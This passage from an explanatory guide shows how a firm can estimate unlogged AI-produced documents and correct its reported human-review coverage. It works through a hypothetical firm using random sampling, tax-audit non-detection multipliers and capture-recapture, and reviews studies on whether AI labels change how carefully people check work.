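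To encourage candour, a firm that only needs a count can promise in writing not to discipline anyone over a verdict or share it with the person who appraises the author, and to delete the individual results once it has the totals. The firm might then discover that somebody pasted client data into a public chatbot and be unable to discipline them. Exempting "serious breaches" would undo much of the promise, because authors wouldn't know what counted as serious. If the law or a client contract obliges the firm to act on certain findings, it should list them before anyone answers. Breaking the promise even once would probably make the next quarter's authors less candid.

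Some authors will refuse to talk, and others will have left the firm or forgotten. Suppose 50 of the 400 documents prove to be AI-produced and another 20 remain unresolved. Leaving out the 20 would give 50 out of 380, or 13.2%, but that assumes AI use was as common among the 20 as among the rest. People who hid AI use have more reason to refuse. Replacing the 20 with documents by more willing authors would have the same flaw.

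When auditors can't examine some items, they ask whether the conclusion would change if all of them were wrong. Counting all 20 unresolved documents as AI-produced gives 70 out of 400, or 1,400 hidden documents, while counting none gives 1,000. The firm can report both figures, but if the gap is too wide to be useful, it needs to resolve more of the 20.

Examiners will also misjudge some documents. If they recognised only 40 of the 50 AI-produced documents, the firm would estimate 800 hidden documents instead of 1,000. If they also mistook 2% of the 350 human-written documents for AI work, they would report 47 and the estimate would rise to 940. That is close to 1,000 only because the errors partly cancel out, so a plausible total doesn't show that the verdicts are reliable.

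### How tax authorities adjust for what auditors miss

Tax authorities have decades of experience with this problem. Some people leave income off their tax returns, so the authorities audit a random sample and scale up what they find. The IMF considers this the most robust way to estimate the gap between the personal income tax people owe and what they pay.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) samples about 14,000 individual returns a year, according to *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016*. Staff first compare each return with what employers, banks and others have reported about the taxpayer. If a simple return agrees with those reports and nothing seems to be missing, they don't contact the taxpayer. The example firm could similarly save time by talking only to authors whose files leave some doubt, though it would then miss retyped drafts.

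In a 1976 study, IRS auditors worked without the outside reports, and the agency then compared their findings with the reports. For every dollar of unreported income the auditors found, they missed another $2.28 that was in the reports. The IRS therefore began multiplying by 3.28 the unreported income that auditors found without such reports.

The IRS later adopted a method that compares auditors. If some find more underreported tax than others on similar returns, the others are probably missing some. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's watchdog, found that this adjustment raised the estimate of tax underreported by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. Almost half of the official estimate is tax that no auditor found. GAO also found that the IRS hadn't analysed why its auditors missed so much.

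The method would be risky for AI-produced documents. Suppose the example firm splits the 400 documents randomly and evenly between two examiners, and one identifies 32 as AI-produced while the other identifies 18. Scaling up the higher rate gives 1,280 hidden documents. But the examiner who found more may be too suspicious rather than more skilled, and the difference is only slightly larger than chance would normally produce. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, tried the method and gave up because it had too few cases per auditor.

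HMRC instead used multipliers from US audits of the late 1970s and early 1980s, and some of its estimates still relied on them in 2020, according to its *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020). For business owners' returns, the central multiplier was 1.908, with a range from 1, which assumes that auditors missed nothing, to 3.075. HMRC had begun to replace these figures with estimates by its own auditors, who judged over three anonymous rounds how much tax goes undetected. *Using the Delphi method to determine a non-detection multiplier* (Johannesson and Maximez, 2023) describes how Sweden's tax agency also used an expert panel. Such a panel can reflect local conditions, but a different panel might produce a different number.

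A firm can measure part of its own error by testing its examiners. The example firm could mix 100 logged documents into the sample without telling the examiners which they were, then count how many the examiners recognised from the drafts and version history alone. If they recognised 80, and no author of a hidden document admitted anything that the files didn't show, the multiplier would be 1 ÷ 0.80, or 1.25, and the estimate would rise from 1,000 hidden documents to 1,250. HMRC also applies its multipliers to the 95% range, according to its *Background quality report* (2025). Here the range would become 925 to 1,575.

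Even this correction is probably too small, because people who logged their AI use had no reason to disguise it. Random tax audits have a similar weakness. They detect common kinds of evasion well but miss a substantial part of the evasion by people with the highest incomes, according to a working paper described in Deloitte's *IRS random audits underestimate noncompliance among high-income taxpayers, new report says* (2021). The office equivalent would be skilled AI users who edit thoroughly and leave no drafts.

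The results also become outdated. Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS projection for 2022 still drew on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. Because AI use is changing so fast, the example firm would need a new sample every few quarters.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then make a second catch and count how many are marked. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population.

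The example firm could use its AI log and a text test as the two catches. The log holds 2,000 AI-produced documents. The test correctly finds 2,400, and 1,600 are on both lists. The test has therefore found 80% of the logged work. If it has also found 80% of all AI-produced work, then:

total = documents in log × documents found by test ÷ documents on both lists

total = 2,000 × 2,400 ÷ 1,600 = 3,000

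| | In the log | Not in the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test finds it | 1,600 | 800 |
| Test misses it | 400 | 200 (estimated) |

The two lists contain 2,800 different documents, so the formula adds 200 that neither list has.

*Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) used capture-recapture to estimate how many people American police killed in 2015. It compared official death records with a database the Guardian had compiled from news reports. There were 487 deaths in both, 599 only in the Guardian's database and 36 only in the official records. The simple formula implies that both missed 599 × 36 ÷ 487 = 44 deaths. Feldman and colleagues used a more elaborate model and also got 44, which brought the total to 1,166. The official records had classified only 45% of these deaths as police-related.

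### What the formula assumes

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four conditions for using two lists: independence, correct matching, equal chances and a closed population. The example firm also has to make sure that everything on both lists is AI-produced.

| Assumption | How it could fail at the example firm | Effect on the estimate of 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
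| The lists are independent, so the test finds logged and hidden work equally often | Authors who hide AI use edit more heavily | Too low |
| Every AI-produced document has the same chance of being on a given list | Authors seldom log short notes, and the test often misses them | Too low |
| The firm matches the lists correctly | It fails to recognise 100 documents that are on both | Rises to 3,200 |
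| Both lists cover the same set of documents | The test list includes 200 extra documents from the next quarter | Rises to 3,250 |
| Neither list contains human-written work | The test list includes 70 false alarms | Rises to about 3,090 |

Unequal chances of being listed can bias the result even if nobody is trying to hide anything. Suppose AI produced 2,000 long documents and 1,000 short ones. Authors log 80% of the long ones and 40% of the short ones, and the test finds 90% of the long ones and 60% of the short ones. The lists still contain 2,000 and 2,400 documents, but now 1,680 are on both, and the formula gives 2,857 instead of 3,000. Applying the formula to long and short documents separately gives the correct 2,000 and 1,000. The French study also made separate estimates for groups where the two sources differed. This only works for differences the firm can see, such as length or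 department.

### When the lists are not independent

The likeliest failure is that the test finds hidden work less often than logged work. Suppose it still finds 1,600 of the 2,000 logged documents but only 500 of the 1,000 hidden ones, or 2,100 in all:

total = 2,000 × 2,100 ÷ 1,600 = 2,625

The true total is 3,000. The firm would estimate 625 hidden documents instead of 1,000, and a hidden share of 24% instead of 33%. The usual margin of error would be only about 30 documents either way, so it would not reveal the mistake.

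The correction for an imperfect detector has the same weakness. If a firm measures its detector's sensitivity using the log, the two methods are the same calculation, so agreement between them isn't evidence that either is right.

The estimate is too low when documents on one list are more likely than others to be on the other list. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that it is too high when they are less likely. Suppose the example firm compared its log with a list of documents staff had drafted with outside chatbots. Staff who use the licensed assistant, whose use the log records, may rarely use anything else. If the second list had 900 documents and only 180 of them were in the log, the formula would give 2,000 × 900 ÷ 180 = 10,000, the total number of documents the firm finished.

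A firm can also create dependence by accident. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied lists of drug users on which one service refers people to another. A referred person appears on both lists only because the first service passed them on. The same would happen at the example firm if a compliance officer saw the test results and asked authors to log the documents the test had found. If they added 200, the log would grow to 2,200 and the overlap to 1,800, and the estimate would fall from 3,000 to 2,933. She should therefore save a copy of both lists before anyone acts on them.

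Random selection guarantees independence, because chance alone decides which documents are in the sample. Doerfler and colleagues use a random sample as the second list for this reason. If the example firm drew 500 of all 10,000 documents, it could expect to find 150 AI-produced ones, 100 of them in the log. The capture-recapture formula gives 2,000 × 150 ÷ 100 = 3,000, with a margin of error of about 325. But the firm already knows that the log contains 2,000 documents, so it only has to scale up the 50 unlogged ones to 1,000 and add the two figures. The total is also 3,000, and the margin falls to about 253. A firm that can examine a random sample therefore gains nothing by using the capture-recapture formula.

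### What a third list adds

A third list can show whether the first two are independent. Suppose the example firm checks every unlogged document that its network records match to AI use, and confirms 720 as AI-produced. If the test found only 360 of these, it recognises about half of hidden work, not the 80% it achieves on logged work. The firm can then apply the formula to hidden documents alone:

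hidden documents = found by test × found through records ÷ found by both = 500 × 720 ÷ 360 = 1,000

This corrects the earlier error, but it assumes that the test and the network records find hidden documents independently of each other. A draft made on a phone leaves no network record, and if authors also edit such drafts more heavily, the estimate will again be too low. The third list also takes a lot of checking, since the firm had 2,400 matched documents to check, six times as many as in the random sample.

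Even with three lists, estimates of the total can differ widely. Jones and colleagues examined lists of people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine, drawn from drug treatment, arrests and probation, which together included 192,551 people. Four statistical models, each with different assumptions about how the lists were related, fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would have selected the one that gave 927,000, which experts considered infeasible. With a fourth list added, of people in prison, the best-fitting model gave an even higher estimate of 1.6 million.

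The usual rule allows any two lists to be related but assumes that their relationship is the same for people on the third list as for people who aren't. Jones and colleagues quote a description of this kind of assumption as an "act of faith". *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that the data can't test it, because it concerns people who are on none of the lists. A firm has to justify its choice of assumption from what it knows about how its lists came about.

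### Work that no list can reach

Capture-recapture can estimate how much work the lists happened to miss, but it can't account for work that had no chance of being on them. If authors never tick the AI box for a spreadsheet and the test can't read spreadsheets, the estimate will leave out every AI-produced spreadsheet. A random sample of finished work would include some of these spreadsheets, and an examiner could ask their authors how they were made.

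The random sample covers only what is in the document system, so even a larger sample would miss work that was never filed there. If the analyst answers a client's question from her phone with an email that a chatbot wrote, and never files a copy, neither the sample nor any of the lists will include it.

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) treats people outside the tax system as a separate problem from income that its auditors miss. It compares census data with tax returns to estimate how many people should have filed but didn't, according to its *Methodology for estimating the individuals not in business income gap*, updated in October 2026. For 2023–24, the ATO put the gap for individuals not in business at A$17.7 billion before recoveries. That included A$5.2 billion for what its random audits failed to detect and A$348 million for people outside the system.

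The example firm has no census, but it could take a random sample of the jobs it invoiced in the quarter and look for the finished work in its document system. If 5% of the jobs had nothing on file, the firm could ask the staff who did them where the work was, then add it to the list of finished work before drawing the next sample. This check would miss the analyst's email if she answered the question for free, because there would be no invoice for it.

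## Correcting and reporting the review coverage figure

To correct its reported coverage of 90%, the example firm needs to know, besides its estimate of 1,000 hidden documents, what share of those documents somebody reviewed.

### The formula

Logged work makes up 1 − h of all AI-produced work, and humans reviewed a share c of it. Hidden work makes up the remaining h. If r is the share of hidden work that got a review good enough to count, true coverage is:

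C = (1 − h)c + hr

Subtracting c from both sides gives the error in the reported figure:

C − c = h(r − c)

The reported figure is therefore too high only if hidden work gets less review than logged work (r < c). If managers approve every document whoever wrote it, r is 100% and the firm's 90% is too low. A claim of 100%, which some Australian agencies in effect make, may be too high but cannot be too low.

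At the example firm, c is 90% and h is one third:

| Hidden work that managers reviewed (r) | Reviewed AI documents | All AI documents | True coverage (C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,800 | 3,000 | 60% |
| Half | 2,300 | 3,000 | 77% |
| 90% | 2,700 | 3,000 | 90% |
| All | 2,800 | 3,000 | 93% |

If the firm knows nothing about r, it can say only that C lies between (1 − h)c and (1 − h)c + h. These bounds are always h apart, which here is 33 points.

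The firm also doesn't know h exactly. From its random sample, it estimates that there are between 740 and 1,260 hidden documents. Over that range, the lower bound falls from about 66% to 55%, while the upper bound rises only from 93% to 94%. Allowing for both kinds of uncertainty, true coverage could be anywhere from 55% to 94%.

### Finding out how much hidden work managers reviewed

The firm can narrow that range without examining more documents by checking whether managers approved the 50 hidden ones already found in its sample of 400. The document system records these approvals. If managers approved 40 of the 50, r is about 80%, and the firm's true coverage is (1,800 + 800) ÷ 3,000, or 87%. Allowing for chance in both h and r, the margin of error is about 4 points, which gives a range of roughly 83% to 90%, about 7 points wide instead of 39.

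A firm that estimated h from an anonymous survey can't do this, because it doesn't know which documents are hidden. It can still get a better lower bound from its approval records. Suppose managers approved 7,400 of the 8,000 unlogged documents. Even if AI produced all 600 unapproved documents, managers must have approved at least 400 of the 1,000 hidden ones. True coverage is at least 2,200 ÷ 3,000, or 73%, if the estimate of 1,000 hidden documents is right.

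Nearly all of these approvals are ordinary reviews by managers who didn't know AI had been used. If none of them counts, r is zero and true coverage is 60% instead of 87%. Whether to count them affects the result far more than sampling error does.

### Whether ordinary review should count

A competent check counts as review whether a person or an AI produced the work. A manager who compares the memo on import rules with the regulation will find a wrong date whether the analyst or the chatbot put it there. If the firm ignored such checks, it would count a memo as unreviewed even after an expert had gone through it line by line.

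But AI and people make different mistakes, so a reviewer who doesn't know about the AI may look for the wrong ones. There is some evidence of this difference in software. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared over 500,000 code samples and found that the two kinds had distinct defects, with more high-risk security flaws in the AI code. In a memo, an obvious example of an AI mistake is an invented source, which a manager seldom looks for in a colleague's work.

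In Founder Reports' April 2026 survey of 2,078 employed Americans (*AI in the Workplace Report*, 2026), 77% said they review a coworker's work more carefully when they know the coworker used AI. Among daily AI users, the share was 80%, so the extra care isn't just suspicion from people who avoid AI.

Software developers give similar answers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written code. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

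These are self-reports, and people can be wrong about how carefully they read. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The participants spent longer looking at the code with that label, up to 60% longer for one complex passage. Many said they had read it more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length as in the other code, which suggests that they read it no more closely. Twelve changed what they looked for. Some checked the logic more carefully, while others trusted AI with logic and concentrated on style. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure how many the participants found.

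Reviewers who read for longer don't necessarily find more errors. In Atlassian's *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, 903 office workers reviewed a proposal for reducing requests to an IT department. The proposal had two basic flaws, including the lack of any plan to get employees to use the new help site. People who saw an AI-polished version spent 62% more time on it than people who saw the rough one, but were 22% less likely to flag one flaw and 15% less likely to flag the other.

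Labelling the polished version "Early Draft" and asking for feedback almost eliminated the effect. The label didn't mention AI, so the experiment doesn't show what an AI label would have done. Polish also made no meaningful difference to how many flaws managers found, which counts in favour of ordinary review because managers do most of it.

The closest test of error detection with and without an AI label used short comments on news stories. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate how logical 32 comments were on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. Each participant saw the same authorship label throughout, or none. Sound comments scored about 3.8 whatever the label, but the flawed ones did not:

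| Label | Average rating of flawed comments |
| --- | --- |
| No label | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

The AI label didn't make people better at recognising fallacies than no label did. They did worse when they believed a human was the main author, and they also finished about three minutes sooner.

A colleague's memo has their name on it, so a manager who opens it is probably more like the readers who saw the human label than those who saw no label. If so, the result is evidence against treating ordinary review as equal to informed review. But those readers were strangers rating comments online, not managers approving a memo. Also, a reader can spot a fallacy from the text alone but has to look up a source to find out that it was invented.

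The result also raises a problem for tick boxes that say "The author used AI". That sounds like a human wrote the text with AI assistance, and that label was no better than the purely human one. The wording "AI wrote the first draft and the author edited it" might make reviewers more alert.

Several other experiments found that labels made little difference. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code, three with planted bugs. A sentence disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on their ratings or the number of comments they left. The study doesn't report how many bugs they found, and some engineers may have missed the disclosure.

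About 98% of these engineers themselves used AI to write code, so they may have reviewed everything as if AI might have written it. If AI use becomes as common in other workplaces, the difference between ordinary and informed review will shrink.

Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code change. Labelling the change as human or AI work had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. In a smaller study, *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues told half of the 28 developers that AI had generated the code they were checking. According to Rahman and colleagues, this increased some kinds of checking and improved some aspects of performance.

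A label saying who wrote something can also bias decisions. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 125 students and professionals to choose between two AI-written fixes for a security flaw, then told them that a human had written one and AI the other. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix.

It's not clear that readers correct text more when they know AI wrote it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) found that telling researchers that AI had written an abstract made little difference to how much they edited it. Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation*, cite an earlier study in which professional translators improved machine translations most when they believed a human had produced them. In their own study of 16 students, the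 effect of students' beliefs about the source seemed to depend on the type of text, but the groups were too small to establish this.

None of these experiments tested whether managers find invented sources in office documents, so they don't justify dismissing ordinary review or assuming that a label makes a review good. It seems better to count reviews by what the reviewer did than by whether she knew about the AI. The example firm could count a review only if the reviewer opened every cited source and checked every figure. This would include a manager who made those checks without knowing about the AI, but not one who read a labelled memo only for tone. Deloitte's study for Western Australia shows that disclosure doesn't replace these checks.

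Most firms probably record only that a manager clicked "approve", so they can't apply this test to past work. They can instead publish two figures, one that includes ordinary review and one that doesn't.

The stricter figure must also count logged documents only if the manager reviewing them knew that AI was used, since a manager may never see the AI log. If managers saw an AI label on only 1,200 of the 1,800 logged documents they reviewed, informed review would cover 1,200 of 3,000 documents, or 40% instead of 60%. The firm could add any hidden documents whose authors had told the manager aloud about the AI use.

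### How the figure can mislead over time

A new rule about AI can move reported and true coverage in opposite directions, because it changes what staff log. The table shows how this could happen at the example firm. It counts ordinary review and assumes that managers review half of the hidden work in every case.

| Situation | Logged | Logged and reviewed | Hidden | Hidden and reviewed | Reported coverage | True coverage |
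| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any change | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 500 | 90% | 77% |
| After an amnesty | 2,800 | 2,360 | 200 | 100 | 84% | 82% |
| After a ban | 500 | 490 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 98% | 60% |
| No new rule, but more hidden use | 2,000 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 70% |

In the amnesty, the firm promises not to punish anyone for declaring AI use, and staff log 800 documents that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Managers can now see which documents need checking, so they review 560 of the 800 instead of 400. Oversight has improved, but a board that sees only the reported figure would think it had worsened. A new disclosure rule could have the same effect.

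Under the ban, staff may use AI only on a few approved projects, and managers review almost all of the documents from those projects. Some staff stop using AI, but others carry on without logging it. The firm can report 98% coverage even though the number of unreviewed AI documents has risen from 700 to 1,010.

If staff instead mostly obeyed a ban, and hidden work stayed at 1,000 documents, true coverage would still fall, to 66%, because most of the well-reviewed work would be gone. But the number of unreviewed AI documents would drop from 700 to 510. A firm should therefore publish the number of unreviewed documents as well as the percentage.

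In the last row, there is no new rule and reported coverage is unchanged. Hidden use has doubled, perhaps because staff have found a better chatbot, but the log does not show the increase.

The firm can guard against these mistakes by publishing the size of its log and a new estimate of hidden work with each coverage figure. If it changes its rules or its threshold, it should say so and estimate hidden work before and after the change. It should also avoid rewarding managers for high reported coverage, because they could reach 100% by getting authors to untick the box on the 200 logged documents that nobody reviewed.

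### A model statement

A good statement gives readers enough information to redo the calculation. The example firm's might read:

> The firm finished 10,000 documents this quarter. It counts a document as AI-produced if AI wrote the first draft or at least one whole section. Its AI log, which combines authors' declarations with the licensed assistant's records, lists 2,000 such documents. Managers who could see an AI label reviewed 1,800 of them (90%). Examiners studied the drafts of a random 400 of the 8,000 unlogged documents, spoke to their authors, and found that 50 were AI-produced. This implies about 1,000 hidden documents (95% range: 740 to 1,260), or 33% of the firm's AI-produced work (27% to 39%). Managers had approved 40 of the 50 without knowing about the AI, and the firm assumes they approved the same share of all hidden documents. Managers therefore reviewed about 87% of AI-produced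 documents (83% to 90%) if those approvals count as review, and about 60% (55% to 66%) if they don't. These estimates leave out work that staff never filed, and the hidden share will be too low if the examiners failed to recognise some AI use.

If the firm hadn't looked up the approvals, the third paragraph would have to state that r is unknown and that coverage lies between 55% and 94%.

If an annual report has room for only one sentence, the firm can write "Managers reviewed 90% of logged AI work and an estimated 83% to 90% of all AI work, including reviews by managers who did not know about the AI." A firm that hasn't estimated its hidden work can still write "90% of logged AI work" instead of "90% of AI work".

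### Questions to ask about someone else's figure

A client, auditor or regulator can learn a good deal about a coverage figure by asking its publisher a few questions:

- **What is the total?** If it comes from a log or register, the figure is reported coverage, whatever the headline calls it.
- **Did anyone count?** A rule that staff must review all AI output is a policy, and a manager's impression that they do is an opinion.
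- **What makes a document AI-produced?** A low threshold can fill the log with lightly corrected emails that take seconds to approve, which raises coverage without any closer review of the important work.
- **How did the organisation look for work outside the log?** A random sample of finished documents is good evidence. The share of employees who admit to concealing AI use is not an estimate of h.
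- **What did reviewers have to check, and did they know about the AI?** A click on "approve" may mean very little.
- **What has changed since the last figure?** A new rule, tool or threshold can make two quarters impossible to compare.

If the publisher has no estimate of hidden work, the reader can calculate how much there would have to be to matter. For coverage to fall to some minimum level T, which is below c but above r, the hidden share would have to be:

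h = (c − T) ÷ (c − r)

Suppose a supplier reports that its staff review 95% of its AI output, and a client wants at least 80%. If nobody reviews the hidden work, true coverage falls below 80% once the hidden share exceeds 16%. If staff review half of the hidden work, coverage falls below 80% only when the hidden share exceeds a third. If they review at least 80% of it, coverage stays at or above 80% however large the hidden share is. A client who accepts ordinary review may therefore learn more by asking whether a manager approves every document before delivery than by asking how many employees use AI in secret.
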